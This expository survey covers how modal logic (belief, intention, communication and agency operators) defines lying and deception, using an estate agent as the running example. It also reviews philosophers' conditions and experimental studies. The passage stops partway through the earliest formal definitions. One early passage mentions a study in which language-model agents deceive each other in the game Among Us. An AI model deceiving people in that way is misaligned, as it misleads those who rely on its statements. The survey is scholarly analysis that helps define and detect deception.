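# Formal definitions of lying and deception for intelligent agents: what modal logic has defined and what is missing

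## Why agents need a definition of lying, and the logic it is written in

An estate agent tells a customer that a flat is newly renovated, although he believes it is not. Most people would call this a lie without asking whether the flat had been renovated or whether the customer believed him. Since the late 1990s, logicians and computer scientists have been trying to define exactly what makes such a remark a lie. Their definitions are formulas about what a speaker believes, intends and communicates, and they have written similar formulas for bullshit, half-truths, withholding information, and deception.

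The estate agent example comes from *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (Heidenreich 2016), which reviews these definitions and uses the example to show where they agree and differ. From here on, a is the estate agent, b is the customer, and p is the sentence "the flat is newly renovated". Both a and b are agents, which in this literature means people or programs that have beliefs and intentions and can communicate.

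The demand for a definition of lying comes largely from designers of multi-agent systems, in which many programs, often with different owners, trade, negotiate or pool information by sending each other messages. Heidenreich points out that in an open system, which agents can join and leave freely, nobody can assume that a newcomer is honest. A program that has to decide how far to rely on a message therefore needs a test for insincerity. If the designer equates lying with saying something false, an estate agent who repeats an error from the owner's brochure in good faith counts as a liar, and a marketplace that bans liars would expel him.

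In *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014) note that some designers may want an agent to be dishonest, such as a care robot that keeps a grim diagnosis from a patient. They also argue that anyone who wants to reason about whether dishonesty is justified first needs an account of what it is. Most later definitions use their logic or a similar one. More recent work also needs such a definition. *Hypergraph Semantics for Doxastic Logics* (2025), a paper on the logic of belief, leaves agents that can lie for future work. Its example is a vote in which some participants misreport their preferences, and the honest ones must act on what they believe because they cannot know whether anyone has lied to them. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has language-model agents play the game Among Us and treats deception as an action that shifts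 the other players' beliefs and votes. A truthful accusation also shifts beliefs and votes, so a definition of deception has to refer to the speaker's own mind.

### Why propositional logic is not enough

Propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", cannot distinguish between what someone believes, what he says and what is true. Suppose agent a believes that a flat is unrenovated but says that it is renovated. If p stands for "the flat is renovated", the logic can record his belief only by listing ¬p ("not p") as true, and his statement only by listing p as true. The list is then contradictory, although there is no contradiction in a man believing one thing and saying another.

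Using a separate letter for each belief, say q for "a believes that p" and r for "a believes that not p", removes the contradiction but also removes any sign that q and r are about beliefs. Both can now be true at once, and there is no way to infer what a believes about the flat's price from what he believes about the flat. A truth table cannot supply the missing connection. It works for "not p" because the truth of "not p" depends only on whether p is true, but a may believe one false sentence and reject another, so the truth of a sentence does not determine whether a believes it.

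A modal operator, such as "a believes that", turns a sentence into a new sentence whose truth can depend on more than the truth value of the original. B_a p stands for "a believes that p". Because B_a p is itself a sentence, another operator can go in front of it. For example, B_b B_a p means that the customer believes that the estate agent believes the flat is renovated. Definitions of lying need this nesting because a liar has plans about what somebody else believes.

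### Possible worlds

The usual way of giving such operators a meaning goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). The idea, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) presents it, is that an attitude like belief divides the ways things might be into those compatible with the attitude and those that are not. Each way things might be is a possible world. A model consists of a set of worlds, a record of which basic sentences are true at which world, and for each agent an accessibility relation, which one can draw as arrows. An arrow for a from world w to world v means that v is compatible with what a believes at w. The truth condition for belief is then:

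B_a p is true at w exactly when p is true at every world that a's arrows reach from w.

The same clause applies with any other sentence in place of p. Two worlds are enough for a first model of the flat.

| World | The flat | a's belief arrows lead to | b's belief arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | renovated (p) | w1 | w1 and w2 |
| w2 | not renovated (¬p) | w2 | w1 and w2 |

Let w2 be the actual world, so the flat is in its old state.

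From w2, the estate agent's only arrow leads back to w2, where ¬p is true, so B_a ¬p is true at w2, meaning that he believes the flat is unrenovated. The customer's arrows lead to both worlds, so B_b p is false because p is false at w2, and B_b ¬p is false because ¬p is false at w1. In a model, having no opinion on p means having arrows both to worlds where p is true and to worlds where p is false. B_a ¬B_b p means that a believes that b does not (yet) believe p. It is true at w2 because a's only arrow leads to w2, where B_b p is false and ¬B_b p is therefore true.

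The model also determines what the customer believes about the estate agent. He believes p at w1 and ¬p at w2. Since the customer cannot rule out either world, she believes that he has an opinion about whether p is true, but she does not know which opinion he holds. This makes him worth asking, and it also puts him in a good position to mislead her.

If a's arrow at w1 is redirected to w2, he believes ¬p at w1 although p is true. The semantics allows such false beliefs. But B_a ¬p is now true at both worlds, and b's arrows reach no others, so B_b B_a ¬p is true as well. This means the customer believes that the estate agent thinks the flat is unrenovated, so she is unlikely to believe him if he says it is renovated. To model a mistaken estate agent whose customer doesn't know what he believes, one needs two worlds in which the flat is renovated, one where he is right about it and one where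 he is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that models with several agents often need such duplicates, because worlds that agree on every basic fact can still differ in what somebody believes.

### Intention, communication and bringing about

I_a p means that a intends that p be the case. The intention operator has its own arrows, which lead to the worlds compatible with what a intends, and it has the same truth condition as belief. Placing a belief operator inside it changes what is intended. I_a p means that the estate agent intends the flat to be renovated, while I_a B_b p means that he intends the customer to believe it is.

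The two-world model cannot represent that second intention. B_b p is false at both w1 and w2, so a's intention arrow can only lead to a world where b does not believe p. The model needs two more worlds, w3 and w4. At w3, which is like the world he is aiming for, the flat is as shabby as before, but b's only belief arrow leads to w4. At w4, the flat is renovated and her belief arrow leads back to w4. The estate agent's own belief arrows at w3 and w4 lead back to where they start. If his intention arrow runs from w2 to w3, then at w2 he intends b to believe that the flat is renovated (I_a B_b p is true) but does not intend it to be renovated (I_a p is false, because p is false at w3).

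C_ab p means that a communicates p to b. Its arrows lead to the worlds that fit what a has communicated. In the flat example, they lead from w2 to w1 and w4, the two worlds where the flat is as he describes it. Heidenreich takes the operator to mean speech or utterance, whereas Sakama and colleagues include any method by which one agent informs another, linguistic or not, so a doctored photograph could count. They also assume that b receives the message as soon as a sends it. C_ab p does not imply that b believes the message.

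For results there is a fourth operator. E_a p means that a brings it about that p, so that p is true because of what a does. Heidenreich traces it to the philosopher Ingmar Pörn. Troquard (2025), in *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency*, gives its basic principles in a current form:

- E_a p → p. What a brings about is the case. If a brings it about that the customer believes the flat is renovated, E_a B_b p, then she does believe it.
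- ¬E_a ⊤, where ⊤ is any sentence that is true by logic alone. Nobody brings it about that the flat is either renovated or not.
- If p and q are logically equivalent, so are E_a p and E_a q.

*Non-normal modalities in variants of Linear Logic* (2015) also counts as part of the usual core the principle that an agent who brings about p and brings about q brings about both together. Troquard's system leaves this principle out.

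Unlike I, E does not take purpose into account. Sergot (2008) stresses in *The logic of unwitting collective agency* that an agent can bring something about by accident or without being aware of it. An estate agent who happens to leave a paint tin in the hall may bring it about that the customer believes the house has been renovated. E_a B_b p is then true, but I_a B_b p is not. E also attributes the result to a particular agent. If the estate agent dresses to look like an expert, but the customer believes it only because a friend told her so, then the friend brought that belief about.

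### The axioms of BIC

The most developed definitions of dishonesty are written in BIC, a modal logic named after belief, intention and communication. *A Modal Logic of Intentional Communication* (Colombetti, 1997) added a communication operator to a language of individual belief, common belief and intention. Sakama and colleagues drop common belief and keep B, I and C. The operator E is not part of BIC, so definitions that need it take it from the logic of agency.

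All three operators of BIC are normal, meaning that they hold of every theorem and are closed under logical consequence. For example, if B_a p is true and q follows from p, then B_a q is true. E cannot be normal, because its second principle rules out E_a ⊤. Every sentence implies ⊤, so if E were closed under consequence, any sentence of the form E_a p would imply E_a ⊤, and no agent could bring anything about.

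In the axioms below, p and q stand for any sentences, a and b for any agents, and ⊥ for a contradiction. The first column gives each axiom's usual name, and the third gives an instance from the flat. Logics are named after their axioms. Belief obeys K, D, 4 and 5, so its logic is called KD45. Intention and communication obey only K and D, so they have the weaker logic KD.

| Axiom | Formula | In the flat |
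|---|---|---|
| K for belief | B_a p ∧ B_a(p → q) → B_a q | If a believes the flat is unrenovated, and that an unrenovated flat needs rewiring, he believes it needs rewiring. |
| D for belief | ¬B_a ⊥ | Since a believes the flat is unrenovated, he does not also believe it is renovated. |
| 4 for belief | B_a p → B_a B_a p | Believing the flat unrenovated, a believes that this is what he believes. |
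| 5 for belief | ¬B_a p → B_a ¬B_a p | Not believing the flat renovated, a believes that he does not believe it. |
| K for intention | I_a p ∧ I_a(p → q) → I_a q | If a intends b to believe p, and intends that if she believes it she makes an offer, he intends her to make an offer. |
| D for intention | ¬I_a ⊥ | a does not intend b both to believe p and not to believe it. |
| K for communication | C_ab p ∧ C_ab(p → q) → C_ab q | If a tells b that the flat is renovated, and that if so it is worth the price, he tells her it is worth the price. |
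| D for communication | ¬C_ab ⊥ | a does not tell b both that the flat is renovated and that it is not. |
| 4 and 5, belief about intention | I_a p → B_a I_a p; ¬I_a p → B_a ¬I_a p | If a intends b to believe p, he believes he does; if he does not intend it, he believes he does not. |
| 4 and 5, belief about communication | C_ab p → B_a C_ab p; ¬C_ab p → B_a ¬C_ab p | a is aware of having told b that the flat is renovated, and of not having told her about the neighbours. |
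| 4 and 5, intention to communicate | C_ab p → I_a C_ab p; ¬C_ab p → I_a ¬C_ab p | What a tells b he means to tell her; what he does not tell her he means not to. |

Besides the axioms, the system includes the tautologies of propositional logic, a rule for inferring q from p and p → q, and three rules for putting B_a, I_a or C_ab in front of any theorem. The system is sound and complete, which means that the provable sentences are exactly those true at every world of every BIC model. It also has some unrealistic consequences, such as that agents believe every theorem of logic.

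Each axiom except K corresponds to a condition on arrows. D makes the relation serial, meaning that every world has at least one arrow out of it. At a world with no arrows, the agent would vacuously believe everything, including contradictions. Axiom 4 makes a's belief arrows transitive, so that if there is an arrow from w to v and another from v to u, there is also one from w to u. Axiom 5 makes them Euclidean, so that if arrows from one world reach both v and u, there is an arrow from v to u. The arrows in the flat satisfy all three conditions.

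The last three rows of the table are the bridge axioms, which connect one operator with another. In terms of arrows, they require a's intentions and what he communicates to be the same at every world compatible with his beliefs as at the actual world. He may be wrong about the flat, but never about what he is saying or trying to do, so BIC cannot represent slips of the tongue. If C_ab p holds, the bridge axiom gives B_a C_ab p. Together with B_a ¬p, this yields B_a(C_ab p ∧ ¬p), which means the estate agent believes that he is telling her something false. The last axiom in the table is more restrictive, since it makes every silence deliberate, including silence about things that never crossed his mind.

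The axioms BIC leaves out matter as much for lying as those it includes. The formula B_a p → p is not an axiom, so beliefs can be false. This is the main difference between the logic of belief and the logic of knowledge. BIC also lacks C_ab p → B_b p, so the customer is free to doubt what she hears. Finally, it lacks C_ab p → B_a p, which would mean that agents communicate only what they believe. That axiom would make the estate agent's remark impossible, because C_ab p would imply B_a p, which together with B_a ¬p violates D. The standard language for messages between programs, FIPA-ACL, does build sincerity into its assertions, as Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*. In BIC, an agent may or may not be sincere on a given occasion, so sincerity can be defined.

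### Sincere communication

Sakama and colleagues define it in two strengths. An agent a sincerely communicates p to b when he communicates it and believes it:

C_ab p ∧ B_a p

The communication is intentional sincere communication when he also intends her to believe it:

C_ab p ∧ B_a p ∧ I_a B_b p

The second is the ordinary case of telling somebody something. The first can occur without the second. For example, the law might oblige the estate agent to mention a planned rise in the service charge. He mentions it and believes it, but hopes the customer is too distracted by the view to register it.

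Neither definition requires p to be true or b to believe it. If a has misread the file and believes the flat is renovated, his remark is sincere but mistaken. Sincerity depends only on the speaker's beliefs and intentions. BIC has no operator for time or change, so it does not describe how the remark affects the hearer.

A few results follow from the axioms. Sincerely communicating p and sincerely communicating q is equivalent to sincerely communicating "p and q". Nobody can sincerely communicate both p and ¬p to the same hearer. A sincere speaker believes that he is being sincere, by axiom 4 and the bridge axioms. And nobody can sincerely say "the flat is renovated, but I don't believe it", which is called a Moore sentence after the philosopher G. E. Moore. To do so, the speaker a would have to believe p, that the flat is renovated, and also believe that he does not believe p. By axiom 4,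 the first belief implies B_a B_a p. The second is B_a ¬B_a p, and axiom D rules out having both.

Moore's sentence sounds odd because people ordinarily take a statement to express a belief. Sakama and colleagues write this convention as C_ab p → C_ab B_a p, and treat it as an optional assumption rather than an axiom. For example, when the estate agent tells the customer that the flat is renovated, he also tells her that he thinks so. Under this assumption, anyone who sincerely communicates p also sincerely communicates B_a p. The estate agent, however, misinforms his customer about both the flat and his own opinion of it.

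The estate agent's remark is not sincere, because he believes ¬p and so, by axiom D, does not believe p. But a speaker can fail to be sincere without believing the opposite of what he says. The formula C_ab p ∧ ¬B_a p is true of the estate agent, who thinks the flat is unrenovated, and also of a colleague who calls every flat on the books "newly renovated" without checking.

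## What philosophers require of a definition of lying and of deceiving

The estate agent and his careless colleague both say something they do not believe, but on the most widely accepted definition only the estate agent lies. The philosopher James Edwin Mahon calls this the traditional definition in *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008). On this definition, a person lies by making a statement to someone else while believing it to be false and intending the other person to believe it to be true. Mahon divides the definition into four conditions, on the statement, the person addressed, the speaker's belief and the speaker's intention.

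Heidenreich uses these conditions to grade formal definitions, checking whether each contains what philosophers require and nothing that they reject. His review, posted in 2016, covers work up to about 2012, first definitions in modal logic and then definitions based on how agent programs are built and communicate. Only a few of them pass. He concedes that no definition of lying has universal support, and says he looked for the conditions that most philosophers accept. He left out some conditions that Sakama had proposed, because Sakama's own formulas were among those he was grading.

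### The conditions for lying

The statement condition requires a liar to use conventional signs, usually words, though a nod or a message in Morse code also counts. An estate agent who started last month and claims more than ten years in the business has made a statement, so he can be lying. Merely dressing like an expert is not lying, because it makes no statement. Silence counts as a statement only where people have settled in advance what it will mean. In the Californian case *People v. Meza* (1987), a prospective juror did not raise his hand in response to questions, and the court took this as a "no" and found him guilty of perjury. Some writers, such as the psychologist Paul Ekman, reject the condition and count withholding information with intent to deceive as lying. Ordinary speakers seem to disagree. In experiments published in 2021, Chernak, Dietrich and colleagues found that almost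 nobody counted an omission as a lie when the answer options gave them more room to express themselves.

The addressee condition requires the speaker to address the person he lies to. A false tax return or advertisement meets this condition, since whoever reads it is an addressee. In one of Mahon's examples, Mickey and Danny both believe that the FBI is tapping their phone, and Mickey tells Danny "The pick-up is at midnight tomorrow" to mislead the agents listening in. He is trying to deceive the agents but is not addressing them, so on the traditional definition he does not lie to them. Some philosophers think that he does.

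Mahon adds that the speaker must believe the addressee is a person who can understand the statement, so nobody can lie to a goldfish, a dog or a robot. A definition for multi-agent systems has to replace Mahon's "person" with "agent".

The untruthfulness condition requires the speaker to believe that the statement is false, whether or not it is. The standard example is Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which Fascist guards interrogate a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, about his comrade Ramon Gris. Ibbieta believes that Gris is hiding with his cousins but tells the guards that Gris is in the cemetery. Gris happens to be there, and the guards arrest him. According to the traditional definition, Ibbieta lied, although what he said was true.

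In another example, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him last night. Mary has not lied. She has made a true statement in order to mislead, which philosophers call a palter.

The fourth condition is the intention to deceive. An estate agent who jokingly names an absurd price for a flat does not meet it. Nor does a servant who tells a visitor "Madam is not at home" when both understand this as a polite way of saying she does not want company.

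A harder case shows that the condition can mean two different things. Maximilian, a crime boss, secretly believes that his henchman Alessandro is a police informant. Maximilian tells him, "There are no informants in my organization." He does not expect Alessandro to believe this, since an informant would know it is false, but he wants Alessandro to think that Maximilian believes it. If a is Maximilian, b is Alessandro and p is the statement, then I_a B_b B_a p is true and I_a B_b p is false. Maximilian intends to deceive Alessandro about truthfulness but not about truth. The traditional definition requires an intention to deceive about truth, so under that definition he is not lying.

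Many philosophers find that result hard to accept and have revised the definition in different ways. Bernard Williams made the intention about truthfulness the essential one. Mahon has proposed a version that accepts either intention. Harry Frankfurt required both the intention about truthfulness and the one about truth, so fewer statements count as lies.

One of the two intentions can also succeed while the other fails. *Editors' Review and Introduction* (van Ditmarsch, Hendriks and Verbrugge, 2020) gives a case in which Alice tells Carol that Bob is a spy. Both women know that he is not, but neither knows that the other knows. Carol still believes that Bob is not a spy and concludes that Alice is mistaken, so she is deceived only about what Alice believes. Heidenreich accepts only the intention about truth, and criticizes one formal definition for using the other.

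A statement can be a lie even if the hearer does not believe it. In Heidenreich's example, an estate agent exaggerates the quality of the parquet to a customer who turns out to be a skilled carpenter. The carpenter recognises the exaggeration at once but would still say that the agent lied. A formula for lying that implied B_b p (the hearer b believes p) would therefore be wrong.

### The conditions for deceiving

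"Deceive" is a success verb, like "persuade", so a speaker who is not believed has not deceived anyone. Heidenreich therefore adds a success condition and an evidence condition to the list, removes the statement condition, and keeps the rest.

Deception usually succeeds by giving the hearer a new false belief, but helping her keep an old one also counts. If a customer already thinks that a flat is renovated but is starting to have doubts, an estate agent who hides the cracked tiles under a rug may deceive her without changing her mind. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, whose 1977 article *The Intent to Deceive* influenced much of this literature, also counted making somebody lose a true belief or preventing her from acquiring one.

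Mahon disagrees, and his distinction between ignorance and error seems right. Someone who does not know the capital of Estonia is in a different state from someone who thinks it is Riga. If a man hides part of the newspaper so that his wife will not read about a distant earthquake, she remains ignorant of it but has no false belief about it. Heidenreich follows Chisholm and Feehan in allowing prevention to count as deception, but he describes the result as the hearer continuing to believe that something is not true. The wife has no such belief, so his description does not cover the newspaper case.

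The evidence condition requires that the deceiver bring about the evidence and that the victim believe because of it. Mahon illustrates it with Andrew, who wants Ben to believe that there are vampires in England. Andrew deceives Ben if he writes a book about English vampires and it convinces Ben, but not if he gets Ben to read somebody else's book or operates on Ben's brain to produce the belief. Under this condition, the estate agent dressed as an expert does not deceive a customer who was convinced by a friend's word.

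Deceiving someone does not require a statement. In Immanuel Kant's example, a man packs a bag as though he were going on holiday, in order to catch a thief. A person can also deceive with a true statement, as when an estate agent remarks that the parquet is shining brightly so that a customer will infer that it is high quality.

Heidenreich keeps the untruthfulness and addressee conditions for deceiving, but Mahon says deceiving has neither. Their disagreement about untruthfulness is mostly a matter of wording. Mahon means that a deceiver can make a truthful statement, such as the parquet remark. Heidenreich applies the condition to what the customer is supposed to conclude, and Mahon also requires the deceiver to know or believe that this conclusion is false.

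The disagreement about addressees is real, because Mickey can deceive the FBI agents without addressing them. But it matters less in practice, since Heidenreich treats the addressee condition as met when a formula has a letter for the hearer, and that letter could stand for an eavesdropper.

A more important difference is that Mahon requires the victim's resulting belief to be false and Heidenreich's list does not. Suppose the estate agent believes that the flat is unrenovated and convinces the customer that it is renovated, but the owner had the work done last month without telling him. This meets every condition on Heidenreich's list, so the estate agent has deceived the customer about the flat. By Mahon's definition he has not, because her belief is true, just as Ibbieta did not deceive his guards about where Gris was. The customer does have one false belief, that the estate agent believes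 what he told her. A definition could count that as deception about his opinion, but it would have to specify that belief separately.

| Requirement | Lying (both authors) | Deceiving (Heidenreich) | Deceiving (Mahon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a makes a statement | yes | no | no |
| a addresses b | yes | yes | no |
| a believes that what he puts across is false | yes | yes, or at least does not believe it | yes |
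| a intends b to believe it | yes | yes | yes |
| b believes it because of evidence from a | no | yes | yes |
| b ends up believing it | no | yes | yes |
| What b believes is false | no | no | yes |

### Lies told with no hope of being believed

Philosophers disagree most about whether lying requires an intention to deceive. Thomas Carson describes a student who has cheated in an examination and knows that the dean knows it. The dean punishes only those who confess, so the student says "I did not cheat" without intending to be believed. In another of Carson's cases, a witness who is afraid of the defendant gives false testimony despite overwhelming evidence and does not expect to convince anybody. Statements like these are called bald-faced lies. If they really are lies, the traditional definition is too narrow.

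Dropping the intention leaves the problem of actors and jokers, who also say things they believe to be false. Heidenreich keeps the condition for exactly this reason. Carson and his allies exclude the actor by other means:

- Carson requires the liar to warrant the truth of the statement, that is, to promise or guarantee, if only implicitly, that it is true. An actor on stage guarantees nothing.
- Roy Sorensen defines lying as asserting what one does not believe. For him an assertion needs only "narrow plausibility", which means that someone who had nothing else to go on might believe it.
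- Don Fallis at first required the speaker to believe that a norm against saying what one believes to be false was in force. Mark Antony's "Brutus is an honourable man" was a counterexample, since the norm applied and Antony was being ironic. Fallis then required an intention to violate the norm by communicating something false.
- Andreas Stokke requires the speaker to propose that the statement become common ground, meaning something that everyone accepts for the purposes of the conversation and believes that everyone accepts.

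Mahon argues that several of these definitions fail to cover the cases that motivated them. Carson concedes that two hardened negotiators do not warrant what they say when each knows that the other is misstating his highest price. But the student and the dean are in much the same position, so if mutual knowledge prevents the negotiators from warranting what they say, the dean's knowledge should also prevent the student from doing so.

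Mahon presents a dilemma for Stokke. Two guests at a party may go along with calling a man "the man drinking a martini" although both know that his glass contains something else. If this kind of acceptance is enough for common ground, then proposing something as common ground hardly amounts to asserting it. If common ground requires more than pretence, it is unclear whether the student is proposing the statement to the dean as common ground.

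Jennifer Lackey tries to count bald-faced lies as lies while still linking lying to deception. She requires only that the liar intend to be deceptive, and she counts concealing information as being deceptive. Her proposal works less well for the student's lie than for some others, because it is hard to say what the student conceals from a dean who already knows everything, unless it is a confession.

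Krstić (2021) offers a case in which the truth is not common knowledge. Tony, a murderer, is hiding in Pinocchio's house when the police knock and ask for him. Pinocchio wants to give Tony away but is afraid of him. The police know that Pinocchio's nose grows when he forms the intention to lie, Pinocchio knows that they know, and Tony has never heard of it. So Pinocchio tells the police that Tony definitely isn't there. Krstić concludes that this is a genuine lie with no intention to deceive. Pinocchio doesn't intend the police to believe him, but he does intend Tony to think he is being protected. He therefore intends to deceive somebody, and the case counts against the traditional definition only if the person deceived has to be the person addressed.

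Since both camps appeal to what people ordinarily call a lie, several researchers have surveyed people's judgments. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* (2013), Arico and Fallis gave 216 undergraduates short stories containing an ordinary lie, an honest statement, a bald-faced lie, and a lie with a disclaimer. The students rated each from 1 ("definitely did not lie") to 7 ("definitely lied"). Bald-faced lies averaged 6.88 and ordinary lies 6.89, and nearly 94% of the students gave the bald-faced lie a 7. The lies with disclaimers, included to test Carson's definition, averaged 6.34. Linda Coleman and Paul Kay (1981) had found a much larger gap, with an average of 4.70 for a statement made without deceptive intent and 6.96 for an ordinary lie.

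These ratings show that people call bald-faced lies lies, but not whether people think the speaker intended to deceive, because the students were asked only whether the speaker had lied and whether it was wrong. Arico and Fallis think it unlikely that 98% of the students saw an attempt to deceive when everyone involved knew the facts or had solid evidence of them. Later work suggests that many people do see one. *Bald-Faced Lies*, a chapter that surveys the experiments, reports that ordinary speakers often judge such statements to be both lies and deceptive.

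In *Bald-Faced Lies, Blushing, and Noses that Grow* (2022), Vladimir Krstić and Alex Wiegmann tried to avoid the problem by using stories in which a sign such as blushing gives the speaker away. Most of their participants thought these speakers lied without intending to deceive. In *Lying by explaining* (2024), Gaszczyk and Krogulska call the overall evidence mixed.

Their own experiments instead change the intention and keep the words the same. A physics teacher at a summer camp explains the Bohr model of the atom, which he knows is false. In one version he thinks a better model would only confuse the children, and in the other he wants to deceive them about what atoms are like. Half of the 120 participants read each version. Of those who read about the well-meaning teacher, 31.7% said he was lying, compared with 70.0% of those who read about the deceiver. A similar pair of stories about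 evolution gave 43.3% and 78.3%. In a second experiment, a teacher described the planets' orbits as circles, and 56.7% said even the well-meaning teacher was lying, compared with 89.8% for the deceiver.

So deceptive intent makes people much more likely to call a statement a lie, which is awkward for Sorensen and Stokke. But the results do not support the formula I_a B_b p either. The well-meaning teacher presumably intends the children to believe what he tells them, at least for now, and he believes that it is false. If so, he meets all four traditional conditions, as the malicious teacher does. The participants seem to respond to whether the teacher wants the children to be worse informed, and no combination of B_b and p inside the intention operator obviously captures that.

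### Whether having no opinion is enough

The estate agent's colleague calls every flat "newly renovated" without checking, and believes neither p nor ¬p. Whether he lies depends on whether the untruthfulness condition requires him to believe that p is false (B_a ¬p) or only not to believe p (¬B_a p).

Heidenreich names Chisholm and Feehan as supporters of the weaker version, but their definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, is narrower. It requires the liar to believe either that p is false or that p is not true. The second condition matters for sentences that may be neither true nor false, such as "All my children need medical attention" when a childless beggar says it. The colleague has no opinion about p and so meets neither condition. In BIC, where every sentence is true or false at every world, both conditions amount to B_a ¬p.

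Other philosophers accept the weaker version. Seana Shiffrin holds that people lie when they assert, without qualification, something they are agnostic about. Sorensen defines lying as asserting what one does not believe, so his definition also counts these assertions as lies. Carson would also include statements that the speaker thinks are probably false. A logic of all-or-nothing belief cannot express that state of mind.

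Van Ditmarsch and colleagues distinguish lying from bluffing, such as saying that John is married when one has no idea whether he is. Their reason is that if John turns out to be married, a liar is surprised, because he believed the opposite, but a bluffer is not. Writers of formal definitions mostly make the same distinction, and they call a statement made without a belief either way "bullshit".

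For deceiving, the case for the weaker condition is better. In Bas van Fraassen's example, Michael has no belief about whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, when in fact it is dangerous. It would be strange to say that Michael did not deceive her just because he had never formed an opinion. Heidenreich allows either version of the condition for deceiving.

### Whether a true statement can be a lie

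Dictionaries often define a lie as a false statement, and a few philosophers include falsity in their definitions, among them Carson, who is willing to drop it. Most others regard Ibbieta as a liar even though what he said turned out to be true. An example from the philosopher Hans Rott, quoted by van Ditmarsch and colleagues, gives some support to requiring falsity. A speaker learns that the "lie" he told was true after all, and says with some relief that he was not really lying.

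*The Truth about Lying* (Turri and Turri, 2015) tested a version of Sartre's story. Federal agents ask Jacob where his friend Mary is. He thinks she is at her brother's house, so to protect her he says she is at the grocery store, but she actually is at the grocery store. In the first experiment, with 170 participants, some had to say whether Jacob lied and others whether he told the truth. Across both questions, 78.3% judged that he lied or did not tell the truth. When Jacob instead gave the agents his honest but mistaken opinion, only 8% did.

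These figures favour the traditional view. But Turri and Turri suspected that participants were seeing the situation through Jacob's eyes, or were using "lied" to express disapproval because they had no better way to do so. In a second experiment, they gave 167 new participants answers that distinguished what Jacob tried to do from what he achieved. Now 88% of those who read about the dishonest but true statement chose "He tried to tell a lie but failed to tell a lie", and only 2 of 41 said he had succeeded. In a third experiment, 80 people chose between "actually did lie" and "only thinks he lied". 90% said he actually lied when the statement was false, and 10% when it was true. Turri and Turri concluded that a statement must be false to be a lie.

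Wiegmann and colleagues replied in 2016 that the new answer options had changed the question. If lying only requires saying what one believes to be false, then someone who tries to lie almost always succeeds, and "tried but failed" makes little sense. Participants might therefore have taken it to mean that Jacob failed to say something false. They repeated both experiments with the truth of the statement included in the answer options, so participants could choose, for instance, that Jacob had managed to lie even though his statement was true. With this wording, 72% in one experiment and 81% in the other said that he lied.

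They also tested the answer format on a man who makes a promise, tries to keep it and fails. He has plainly made a promise, but the format led most participants to choose "tried to make a promise but failed to make a promise".

BIC shows why "only thinks he lied" is an odd answer to offer. In BIC an agent is never wrong about what he communicates, believes or intends. If lying consists only of the four traditional conditions, anyone who believes that he has lied to b has lied to b, and "only thinks he lied" applies to nobody. If the definition also required ¬p, Jacob would still believe that he had lied, since he believes ¬p, but he would be mistaken.

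Turri and Turri returned to the question in 2021 with a story about Karen, who tells her neighbour that her children did not swim in his pool. She thinks that they did, and they did not. Given a choice between "thinks she lied and did actually lie" and "thinks she lied but did not actually lie", 74% chose the latter. Wiegmann answered in 2023 with three experiments on the same story:

- Of 300 participants, half received an explicit instruction to answer from their own perspective, using all the facts. It made no difference: 73.3% said that Karen lied with the instruction and 72.7% without it.
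- Another 600 took part in an experiment where some saw Turri and Turri's answers and then had to classify their own choice. Of the 266 who had chosen "did not actually lie", 58% went on to classify their answer as "Karen did lie".
- When 150 people chose between "lied although what she said was factually true" and "did not lie because what she said was factually true", 82% said that she lied.

The second result is especially strong evidence against Turri and Turri's reading because it comes from the people whose answers they had counted as support. The evidence now favours a definition of lying that does not require falsity. Still, about a quarter of participants regularly say that Karen or Jacob did not lie, and Turri and Turri allow that "lie" may have more than one sense.

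### Whether deceiving has to be intentional

Jonathan Adler, like Chisholm and Feehan, holds that people can deceive without intending to. Suppose Steffi tells Paul that there is a talk on "Lewis and the Christians" on Friday. She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul comes to believe that the talk is about C. S. Lewis. On Adler's view, Steffi may have deceived Paul. Most of the philosophers Mahon cites hold that deceiving must be intentional. Carson, for example, uses "mislead" for causing a false belief, whether or not on purpose, and "deceive" only for doing so on purpose.

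Heidenreich follows the majority in requiring intention. Whether the designer of a marketplace should do the same depends on what she needs the definition for. Steffi's innocence matters if the designer wants to know which agents to punish, but not if she wants to know which messages leave buyers with false beliefs. For the second purpose, E_a B_b p ∧ ¬p (a brings it about that b believes p, and p is false) may be enough. That formula fails Heidenreich's test because it contains no intention, yet it describes a case that Chisholm and Feehan would call deception. Similarly, a definition of lying that leaves out the intention to deceive fails his test but may still satisfy Sorensen. Passing or failing the test therefore measures agreement with one contested list of conditions, and a formula that fails may accurately express a rival view.

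## Formal definitions of lying

The earliest formal definitions of lying define it as saying what one takes to be false. They combine an operator for uttering something with an operator for what the speaker knows or believes, and include neither an intention nor a hearer. Later definitions add that the liar wants a hearer to believe something, but differ on whether this is the statement itself or only that the speaker believes it.

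### Saying what one knows or believes to be false

Tzouvaras (1998), in *Logic of Knowledge and Utterance and the Liar*, started from S5, the standard logic of knowledge, and added an operator for utterance. K_a p means that a knows that p, and U_a p means that a utters p. S5 has an axiom that the logic of belief lacks, K_a p → p, so nobody can know something false. Tzouvaras was interested in the Liar paradox, the puzzle about a man who says "I am lying", and he had to settle what "lying" means before he could deal with it. He gave three versions:

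- L1: (U_a p ∧ ¬K_a p) ∨ (U_a ¬p ∧ ¬K_a ¬p). The speaker utters p, or its opposite, without knowing it to be true.
- L2: (U_a p ∧ K_a ¬p) ∨ (U_a ¬p ∧ K_a p). The speaker utters the opposite of what he knows.
- L3: (U_a p ∨ U_a ¬p) ∧ ¬K_a p ∧ ¬K_a ¬p. The speaker utters p or its opposite and does not know which is true.

Every case of L1 falls under exactly one of L2 and L3, because anyone who utters p without knowing that p is true either knows that p is false or does not know whether p is true.

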